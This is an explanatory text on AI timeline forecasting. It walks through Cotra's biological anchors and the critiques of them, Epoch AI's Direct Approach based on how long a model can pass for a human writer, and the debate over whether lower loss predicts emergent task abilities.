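Cotra began her argument for long horizons with how slowly machines learn. GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, so developers might need trials of similar length to tell which of two models learns better.

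She also described ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a good decision without waiting for its consequences, and a long chain of reasoning may be divisible into steps that a model can learn separately. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played very well after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes. Cotra therefore calculated separate thresholds for short, medium and long horizons, and added three estimates that use biology differently.

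| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
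| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | – | Higher than the evolution anchor | 10% |

### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so the brain performs:

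10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 and a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Cotra thought the figure was much too low. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had practiced for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Babies may also be born with knowledge that a network has to learn, such as what a face looks like. She raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

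She then adjusted the lifetime anchor again, based on the models companies had already trained. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. If a transformative model needed no more than that, some company would presumably have built one, so she ruled out anything below 10^23 and gave less weight to values up to 10^27. This raised the anchor's median to about 10^28.

For the genome anchor, Cotra replaced the 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and engineers might be able to do the same. But such a network would perform over 10 million operations per parameter every second, and nobody knew how to design one. Cotra also estimated that, if this approach worked, a few million dollars would have been enough to train a mouse-sized model to learn new video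 games as quickly as people do. Nobody had done it, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, the product of about 10^16 seconds of animal evolution and 10^25 FLOP per second. Cotra got that rate by assuming a typical population of 10^21 tiny animals, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOP per second.

Cotra set the weights by her own judgment. The three lowest anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the midpoint falls around 3 × 10^34 FLOP. In the 10% of cases where no anchor was high enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. After adding forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms, she got a median arrival date of about 2050 and a roughly 15% probability of arrival by 2036 (Cotra, 2022, *Two year update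 on my personal AI timelines*).

### Yudkowsky's three objections

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that better estimates of these quantities would not help, because the method itself was wrong. His argument has three premises.

**Equal resource use does not show equal ability.** The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and Yudkowsky thought they would use computation just as differently. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do many things in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another, which lets it do some tasks with much less computation. He concluded that a well-designed AI would need less computation than a brain.

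This is a good objection to inferring ability from speed alone, but it is weaker against the part of Cotra's estimate that comes from machine learning, because experiments show that networks improve with more training compute. Those experiments don't show that a network must be as large as a brain, however, and the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors are all based on a model of about that size.

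**The compute required depends on algorithms that nobody has found yet.** Yudkowsky wrote that the arrival date of AI depends on available hardware, knowledge of how to build AI, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters could graph only the available hardware. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that they would halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would switch to different methods rather than reduce the compute that the same method needs.

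Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress on the past. At that rate, a developer using only the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much compute. He found this implausible.

Measurements from chess partly support him. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano reported that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost more, by over a thousandfold. But better software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not have reached it with any practical amount of compute. The amount of compute a better algorithm saves therefore depends on how good the result has to be, and nobody can measure it for a task that no existing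 program can do.

**The same method had misled forecasters before.** Yudkowsky cited Moravec as having predicted human-level AI for 2010, though Christiano and others think this misreads him. He also cited Kurzweil and someone who, in about 2006, had used the computation performed during evolution to argue that AI was far away. He added Platt's law, a joke that every AI forecast puts the goal thirty years ahead, as Cotra's median did.

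This premise is the weakest of the three. Earlier failures are a reason to be suspicious of Cotra's calculation, but they don't show where it is wrong. Not all of the earlier forecasts had clearly failed either, since Kurzweil's date of 2029 had not arrived.

### Can the estimate serve as an upper bound?

Cotra reasoned that by the time developers could afford her route to transformative AI, somebody might have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, her date is a soft upper bound, so it would be somewhat surprising if transformative AI took much longer.

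Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, but accepted most of the criticisms he had heard. He agreed that her calculation treats compute as the only major obstacle and that it probably isn't. Developers also need researchers, experiments and some way to give a model a huge number of attempts at the task that matters. A breakthrough in algorithms could bring the date forward, or a lack of suitable training tasks could delay it for a very long time.

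He still thought the calculation was informative about long periods. By 2060, developers would probably be able to afford enormous training runs, and they would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He put the probability of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. The comparison with Moravec didn't bother him, as he thought Moravec's forecasts were impressive for predictions made decades in advance.

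An amount of computation is an upper bound only if training with that much would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related difficulty in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. If engineers' algorithms are at least as good as biology's, the computation biology used is an upper bound. But the three horizon anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, combine the brain's size with the training methods of 2020, and no animal learned that way.

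The evolution anchor is better supported, because evolution did produce human intelligence. But its training environment was a whole planet, which developers would have to replace with something that takes much less computation to run.

### How fast did effective compute grow?

Cotra's threshold is measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so progress towards it depends on effective compute. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviewed her 2020 forecast using an assessment that John Crox published in 2025. Crox had compared a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

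Davidson's 2023 version allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Both forecasts assumed that algorithms became about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimated a factor of 3. Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of her model least. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition programs. The best program of 2019 could match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, with 1/44 of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative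 AI because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test but could not yet test for transformative ability directly.

Alexander estimates that the required compute is about twelve orders of magnitude above the 2020 level. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to the assumed factor of 3.6, physical compute contributed about 2.8.

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
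|---|---|---|
| As the forecasts assumed | 3.6 | 22 |
| With Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 4.7 | 18 |
| With Epoch AI's rate for algorithms | 8.3 | 13 |
| With Epoch AI's rates for algorithms and physical compute | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the assumed rate gives 2042 and the observed rate gives 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042, so growth in her model averaged less than 3.6 a year over the whole period.

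Even if Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unchanged, the wait would have been 18 years, as the second row shows, so her caution was not the main problem. Alexander explains that algorithms seem to improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Yudkowsky's second objection was similar. He had expected researchers to find routes that needed less computation than the one Cotra described, but he thought these would come from an entirely new kind of AI. Alexander sees no such change so far, though he considers the reasoning models of 2024 important.

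Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized the model for using a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range. A range would have shown how strongly the forecast date depended on that rate and given more weight to early dates.

### What the new growth rate cannot settle

The correction makes the trend more accurate, but it provides no evidence that 10^35 FLOP, or any other amount, is enough for transformative AI. The 2030 date also depends on the threshold in Davidson's model, and Crox's new growth rates are not a test of that threshold. Alexander notes that 2030 matches what many people now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts.

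Alexander also tries to test the anchors against what AI systems can now do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has found that they can complete many tasks that take people an hour or more. He concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds, because systems have passed that point without becoming human-level. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example. A model might learn from short examples and then do long tasks, as Cotra suggested, so METR's results can't be used to determine which of her horizons is correct.

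The low anchors can be tested as compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, matching that training run with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^29 FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Cotra's standard for transformative AI was a tenfold speedup in economic growth, which has not happened. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor but does not disprove it, because she gave it a wide range of values.

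If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon median in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, forecasters could conclude either that the threshold is higher, perhaps at the long-horizon figure of 10^38, or that compute alone was not enough because developers still lacked the right training tasks or algorithms. The compute record alone would fit both explanations. Researchers can compare Cotra's anchors with the compute a transformative system took only after someone has built one.

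## How is a loss curve turned into a date?

Hoffmann's formula predicts the same loss for a model whether a developer trains it in 2022 or 2042. To get a date, a forecaster needs to know what loss the capability requires, how much training compute will reach that loss, and when developers will be able to afford that much compute. The scaling law gives only the compute needed for a given loss. To estimate when developers will be able to afford it, forecasters extrapolate spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, much as Moravec extrapolated the price of computers.

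Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to base their threshold on the loss itself rather than on the brain, which Cotra had used. They complained that forecasts anchored to biology, including Moravec's, usually predict only human-level AI and no earlier milestones, so nobody can test them on weaker systems. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, is to estimate how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell that a machine wrote it.

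### How many tokens give a model away?

A model's loss on human text is the sum of two quantities. One is the entropy of the text, which even a perfect predictor can't remove. The other is the extra surprise that comes from the model's wrong probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that a person writes x next, and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. Barnett and Besiroglu take Hoffmann's irreducible loss, E, to be the entropy of human text. The rest of the loss, or excess loss, is then the divergence between the model's text and human text.

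Suppose that people finish a certain sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, while a model gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. An ideal judge knows all four numbers and starts with even odds on whether the writer is human. If she reads "coffee", the odds in favor of a human double, because 1/2 is twice 1/4. If she reads "tea", they fall to two-thirds of what they were. When the writer is in fact human, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by:

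½ ln(2) + ½ ln(2/3) = 0.144 nats per word

This is the divergence. If every word supplied that much evidence, she would reach odds of 100 to 1 after about ln(100)/0.144, or 32 words. In general:

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) / excess loss

The approximation ignores cases where the evidence misleads the judge, but this changes the answer by only about 2% at these odds. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25 by Hoffmann's formula, so an ideal judge could identify its writing in fewer than 20 tokens.

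Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the number of samples a judge needs to reliably tell the model from a human. In their chess example, a grandmaster has to see 250 moves before she can reliably tell a program from another grandmaster. Nearly every game would end before then, so Barnett and Besiroglu would expect the program to play about as well as a grandmaster or better.

To forecast transformative AI, Epoch AI needed a task whose automation would change the economy, and it chose scientific research. The text that has to pass is therefore something like a scientific paper. Epoch AI estimates that an average paper is 5,600 tokens long, but its forecast assigns an 80% chance that the right length is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens.

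### How good are human judges?

Take a long paper of 13,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words, and a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1. For the model to last the whole paper, its excess loss can be at most ln(100)/13,000, or about 0.00035. With Hoffmann's published constants, and with compute (C) divided in the best way between model size and text, the formula becomes:

excess loss = 814 × (C/6)^−0.1535

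The factor of 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. Setting the excess loss to 0.00035 gives about 10^42 FLOP, more than 10^18 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

That threshold is for an ideal judge. People miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence in each token by a slowdown factor. A judge with a factor of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens, so the model's excess loss can be 50 times as high, and the threshold falls to about 10^31 FLOP. This one assumption lowers the threshold by eleven orders of magnitude because excess loss falls very slowly with compute. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

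| Slowdown factor of the judge | Excess loss allowed | Compute with Hoffmann's constants (FLOP) | Compute with the 2024 refit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.00035 | 10^42 | 4 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 5 × 10^35 | 10^33 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 10^31 | 10^29 |
| 250 | 0.089 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^25 |

The last column applies the same calculation to the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated when they corrected Hoffmann's fit.

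Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. The result was a median of 53, with 15% of the probability below 10 and 15% above 290. Epoch AI calls this perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The range between 10 and 290 alone corresponds to almost ten orders of magnitude of compute, and the range of text lengths to about thirteen.

The example agrees reasonably well with the original calculations. The 2023 paper's middle values are about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 53, and its chart uses 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. These values give a threshold of about 10^34 FLOP. In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for AI, ran the notebook that accompanied the paper and got a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP. The notebook uses whole distributions rather than middle values, so an exact match would be surprising.

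Existing models provide a rough check on the highest slowdown factors. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than either figure in the table's last row. If human judges were 250 times slower than an ideal one, a model trained with that much compute should be able to write a long scientific paper that experts can't identify as machine-written. Either judges are faster than that, or the method is wrong about what such a model can write, or writing such papers is not enough to transform the economy.

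Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers would reward them for deciding quickly and for being right about 90% of the time, then compare the number of words they needed with the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating this with several models would also show whether the factor stays constant as models improve, as the method assumes.

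### Why call the result an upper bound?

A machine doesn't have to write like a scientist to do science, and imitating a scientist's writing over thousands of tokens may be much harder than doing the research. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their threshold as the most compute that developers should need. Convergence Analysis adds that AI might transform the economy by some route other than science, which could also take less compute.

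The reasoning models introduced in 2024 show how the bound could be loose. Their developers reward correct answers instead of resemblance to human text, so a model can get better at mathematics while its writing becomes easier to recognize as machine-written.

In July 2023 Epoch AI began adjusting for this. Its interactive model now moves every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10^31 becomes about 2 × 10^29, and one of 10^42 becomes about 10^37. Epoch AI thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remained the leading approach. The fraction is based on that opinion rather than on an experiment.

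The starting point of 10^25 was roughly the largest training run of the time. The original distribution gave some probability to requirements below it, although developers had reached that level without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assumed that each year at a given level of compute brings some chance of transformative AI, and that this chance rises with compute. Each year without it then lowers the probability of requirements near the current level, but only slightly lowers the probability of much higher ones. They chose this over cutting the distribution off at 10^25 because a failure there also makes 2 × 10^25 less likely to be enough.

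### From compute to a calendar

Epoch AI's interactive model then has to estimate when developers will reach the threshold. Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million and assumed that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP:

61,000,000 × 4 × 10^17 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to its separate estimate for GPT-4. From there the model extrapolates three trends:

- Spending on the largest run grows quickly at first, then slows as it approaches a maximum share of gross world product. Epoch AI's 80% range for that share is 0.014% to 1.46%.
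- Chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, partly because manufacturers specialize them for AI. The model caps the extra gain from specialization at a factor of 250.
- Algorithms improve at a rate taken from computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year, and adjusted for the possibility that language models improve faster or slower. They too have a limit, with a median of about 160,000 times the efficiency of 2023.

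A simplified calculation shows how much the limits on spending and algorithmic progress matter. Suppose that each year spending grows by 63% (the middle of the range Epoch AI first used), algorithms improve 2.5-fold and chip performance per dollar rises by 49%. Effective compute then grows about sixfold a year and reaches 10^31 FLOP in about 2030. It would reach 10^42 FLOP in about 2044 if growth never slowed. But at the median limits, better algorithms and higher spending can together raise effective compute only about 400 million-fold, and cheaper chips have to supply the rest, which takes until around 2070. With these limits, changing the judge's slowdown factor from 50 to 1 delays the date by about four decades.

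Convergence Analysis found a similar pattern in Epoch AI's full model, which gave a median of 2033 at the time.

| Change to the model | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor between 5 and 100 instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2039 |
| Text ten times longer | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

When the group changed these inputs in the other direction, the median moved much less and never fell before 2025. The model already excluded most requirements near 10^25 FLOP, so the median could not move much.

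With Epoch AI's default inputs, the original model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% probability of it by 2050. Epoch AI presented these figures as the result of a well-informed extrapolation and said they were not its staff's overall view.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced Epoch AI's trends in spending and algorithms with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts from several fields and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

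| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

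The difference in spending growth delayed the dates most, closely followed by the difference in algorithms. The participants were too cautious about both trends, judging by Epoch AI's later estimates that training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year and that algorithms improve about threefold a year. Their forecasts closed in October 2022, before some of the research that Epoch AI relied on.

But even with these slow trends, the model produced a probability 14 times as high as the one the superforecasters stated. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The tournament's question required world output to exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year, whereas the model counts transformative AI as arriving once compute passes the threshold. A forecaster could expect compute to pass the threshold by 2050 but expect the growth much later, or never. The comparison can't separate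 doubts about the threshold from doubts about what would follow.

### Does passing for an expert require an expert's competence?

A good argument supports the Direct Approach's bridge assumption. If a model made mistakes that a scientist would not make, a judge could identify it by looking for them. A model with no detectable differences from a scientist would therefore make no such mistakes.

The argument is strongest for the ideal judge, who can use any difference at all, and gets weaker as the judge gets worse. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 who accepts a 13,000-token paper has missed evidence that an ideal judge would have found sufficient after 260 tokens. Some of that evidence may be harmless, such as a slight preference for certain words, but some may be a subtle error in a proof. The slowdown factor does not distinguish between them, so the calculation that produces a threshold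 of 10^31 FLOP rather than 10^42 does not show that the remaining differences are unimportant.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had commented on the paper, published *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* in 2023. He found the approach elegant and recommended publication, but the slowdown factor irritated him. He argued that people who knew they updated 50 times too slowly could correct for it. He thought human judges were more likely to make errors, taking some evidence of a human as evidence of a machine. Barnett and Besiroglu partly answer this in the paper by also describing a judge who notices only a fiftieth of the evidence, and so can't correct for the clues she missed. They show that on average she needs the same number of tokens as the judge who updates slowly. Neither version includes a judge who reads a clue the wrong way.

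Sempere also questioned whether evidence builds up evenly. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that clearly reveals the text is machine-written, as image generators did when they drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. The formula assumes that a judge stops close to her target certainty, but one such mistake can take her far past it.

A similar problem arises with long documents. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics stay the same throughout and that a long enough sample is representative. They acknowledge that this is not strictly true, because a word may depend on something written arbitrarily far back. A scientific paper has many such dependencies. A model could predict nearly every token well and still write a conclusion that contradicts the paper's data table, and this error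 would barely raise the model's average loss.

Loss also measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, but in the judge's test the model writes the text itself. An early mistake becomes part of its input, and it may have to continue from a passage unlike any in its training data. This hardly matters if the model is very close to human writers in every context, but we can't tell whether it is from its average loss on human text.

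When Barnett presented the method online, several readers objected to using a scientific paper as the test. They argued that an important paper goes beyond earlier work, so a model that matches the pattern of past papers might only restate what is known. Barnett replied that models like GPT-3.5 already produced new work, such as poems, and that he was trying to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences. Another reader pointed out that most science involves observing the world, which nobody can do by reading text. Barnett largely agreed. He said that transformative AI might not follow soon after machines that reason well, and that he had not defended the assumption that it would.

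His answer means that the threshold gives, at most, a date for a machine that can reason on paper as well as a scientist. A date for transformative AI also requires an estimate of how quickly such machines would speed up laboratories, factories and the rest of the economy, and the Direct Approach doesn't include one.

### Is the irreducible loss the entropy of human text?

The required excess loss is tiny, so the method depends heavily on knowing E, the loss at which the excess is zero. Sempere called E a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by fitting it together with the formula's four other constants. One of Barnett's online critics said that E need not be related to the entropy of language at all. It is the loss that one kind of model would approach on one collection of text, and a different design might reach a lower loss.

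Barnett accepted this. He thought E would equal the entropy only for a flexible enough kind of model, and that the loss of real models would probably level off above it, partly because they can process only a limited amount of preceding text at once.

The calculation would fail if the true entropy were lower than E by just 0.03, the standard error in the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. A model that reached E would still have an excess loss of 0.03, so an ideal judge could identify it after about 150 tokens and a judge 50 times slower after about 7,700. According to the formula, no amount of compute would let this kind of model write a 13,000-token paper without being identified, so 10^31 FLOP would not be an upper bound on the compute needed. If the true entropy is higher than E, less compute would be needed than calculated.

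The threshold depends strongly on the estimate of E, as the 2024 refit shows. Reaching a fixed loss of 1.85 requires far more compute under the refit than under Hoffmann's constants. Reaching the Direct Approach's target requires less (table of slowdown factors), because that target moves with E. With a slowdown factor of 50, the model has to reach a loss of about 1.71 under Hoffmann's fit but only about 1.83 under the refit, whose curve also approaches its limit faster.

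Convergence Analysis reran the original notebook with the refitted constants, which corrected an error in a fitting program. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. Besiroglu and colleagues had excluded five unusual training runs from their main fit. Including them lowered the median requirement further, to 10^33 FLOP, and moved the median date to 2040.

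Entropy also differs between kinds of writing. Hoffmann's team trained its models mostly on general text from the internet, but the forecast is about scientific papers. Barnett acknowledged the mismatch and said he had no scaling data for scientific text.

### How far does the curve have to stretch?

A threshold of 10^31 FLOP is about 17 million times Chinchilla's compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits already disagree widely at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Their algorithm finds the highest and lowest predictions among all the nearly optimal fits. A forecaster could use that range instead of a single curve.

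Epoch AI allows for some uncertainty in the constants. It gives the data exponent, 0.28, a standard deviation of 0.05. In the worked example with a slowdown factor of 50, moving the exponent by one standard deviation changes the threshold from 10^31 to about 4 × 10^28 or 5 × 10^34. This range probably overstates the uncertainty from the exponent, because changing it while keeping the other constants fixed produces curves that no longer fit the original training runs. But every curve in the range has Hoffmann's form, so the model does not account for the possibility that the form is wrong.

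That possibility matters most close to the limit, where the Direct Approach sets its threshold. An excess loss of 0.018 is about 1% of the total, so a formula could predict a model's loss to within 1% and still be wrong about whether the model passes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several rival formulas and notes that, with enough compute, the irreducible loss dominates Hoffmann's formula and every way of dividing the compute works equally well. The paper concludes that extrapolation has no practical use at that point.

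Kaplan's pure power law, which *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares with Hoffmann's, has no constant term that could serve as the entropy of human text. A forecaster who preferred Kaplan's law would have to estimate that entropy in some other way before using the Direct Approach.

The supply of text is a more practical obstacle. By Hoffmann's constants, the best use of 10^31 FLOP is to train a model with about 6 × 10^13 parameters on 2.8 × 10^16 tokens, around 20,000 times the amount of text used to train Chinchilla. If developers can't find or produce that much new text, they will need more compute than the formula implies, or may not reach the required loss.

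Sempere described the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on the scaling laws continuing to hold. He had no objection to this kind of forecast and thought it would be a useful input to other forecasts. Barnett was more doubtful. He wrote that the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, although he thought existing models were probably worse.

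### What Epoch AI did with the method

Epoch AI kept revising the trends, and in October 2023 it raised its estimates of how fast spending would grow and algorithms would improve. It switched off the model's interactive controls in March 2024, but the page still shows a forecast. The median date for transformative AI is now 2029 instead of 2036, with a 57% probability by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

The page still lists the 2022 scaling constants, although Epoch AI's researchers published the corrected fit in 2024 and told Convergence Analysis that they intended to update the model. It also lists the constant A as 306 instead of 406. If the simulations used the wrong figure, the threshold in the worked example would be about half what it should be, but that error is negligible compared with the other uncertainties. The slowdown factor and the length of text still come from the staff poll.

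Barnett and Besiroglu hoped to reduce those uncertainties by experiment. They suggested timing human judges and applying the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute it took to reach human level. If the predicted upper bounds for these games were too low, that would count against the method. If they were too high by a consistent factor, forecasters could use that measured factor as a correction instead of Epoch AI's two-sevenths. The forecast page reports no results from either test.

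Epoch AI has put much more work into measuring the trends that turn a compute requirement into a date. Its *AI scaling* page collects its research on training compute, data and hardware, and its database covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. These records can greatly improve an estimate of when developers will have 10^31 FLOP, but they contain no measurements of how long a model can write before an expert recognizes the text as machine-written.

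## Does lower loss predict ability at tasks?

Barnett and Besiroglu tried to interpret a loss by working out how long a model could pass for an expert. A more common approach is to test models on downstream tasks, such as exam questions or coding problems, and see how their scores change as the loss falls. Inferring general capability from loss this way assumes that lower loss brings higher scores on particular tasks, and that a model with high scores is generally capable. Researchers can test the first assumption on existing models.

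### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden jump

Suppose a model has to answer an arithmetic question, the right answer is ten tokens long, and it gets no credit unless all ten are right. If its average loss on those tokens is L, the probability that it produces the whole answer is:

e^(−10L)

The model succeeds 0.7% of the time with a loss of 0.5 per token, 37% with a loss of 0.1, and 82% with a loss of 0.02. The table also shows success rates for shorter and longer answers.

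| Average loss per token | One-token answer | Ten-token answer | Hundred-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 82% | 14% |

The loss falls by the same factor from each row to the next, but the ten-token score hardly changes at first and then rises to 82% in two steps. Someone who looked only at the scores would have had little warning of the rise, and even less if the test were small. A model that succeeds 0.7% of the time scores zero on a 100-question test about half the time, but on 10,000 questions it would get about 67 right, enough to show progress.

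These losses are far below the 1.9 nats per token of a model like Chinchilla because they are measured only on the answer. Ordinary text has an irreducible loss, but a sum has only one right answer, so the loss on its digits can approach zero. A scaling law for average loss on web text therefore doesn't directly give the losses in this table.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of jumps like this. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

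| Task | Model family | Training compute at which scores rose above chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of answering truthfully | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

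GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context task when shown a single example, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training method was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, and its scores rose well above chance when Google increased compute about eightfold. More compute was enough to improve performance on the task, even though the smaller models' scores had given no sign that it would be.

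Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could produce such jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they measured the loss on the right answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on many tests where the model only has to choose between given options. The improvement in loss also didn't let them predict the scale at which a jump would come.

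Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric rather than from sudden changes in the models. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose sharply on questions with long answers, as the ten-token example would suggest. When they rescored the same outputs with continuous measures, which give credit for getting closer, most of the curves became smooth. They wrote that the claimed abilities "evaporate" with a different metric or with enough test questions to detect very low success rates.

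Others found jumps that remained after the metric was changed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and French–English translation. It also criticizes the statistic Schaeffer's team used to count emergent abilities. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would fall below the team's cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump.

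Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, and measured accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports sudden changes in several continuous measures of small models' behavior, such as word length and vocabulary.

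These results show that a continuous metric doesn't always remove a jump. But none of Du's three measures is the loss on the right answer, which could have been falling steadily before the tipping point. Wei's team had found that this loss improved early, though on different tasks.

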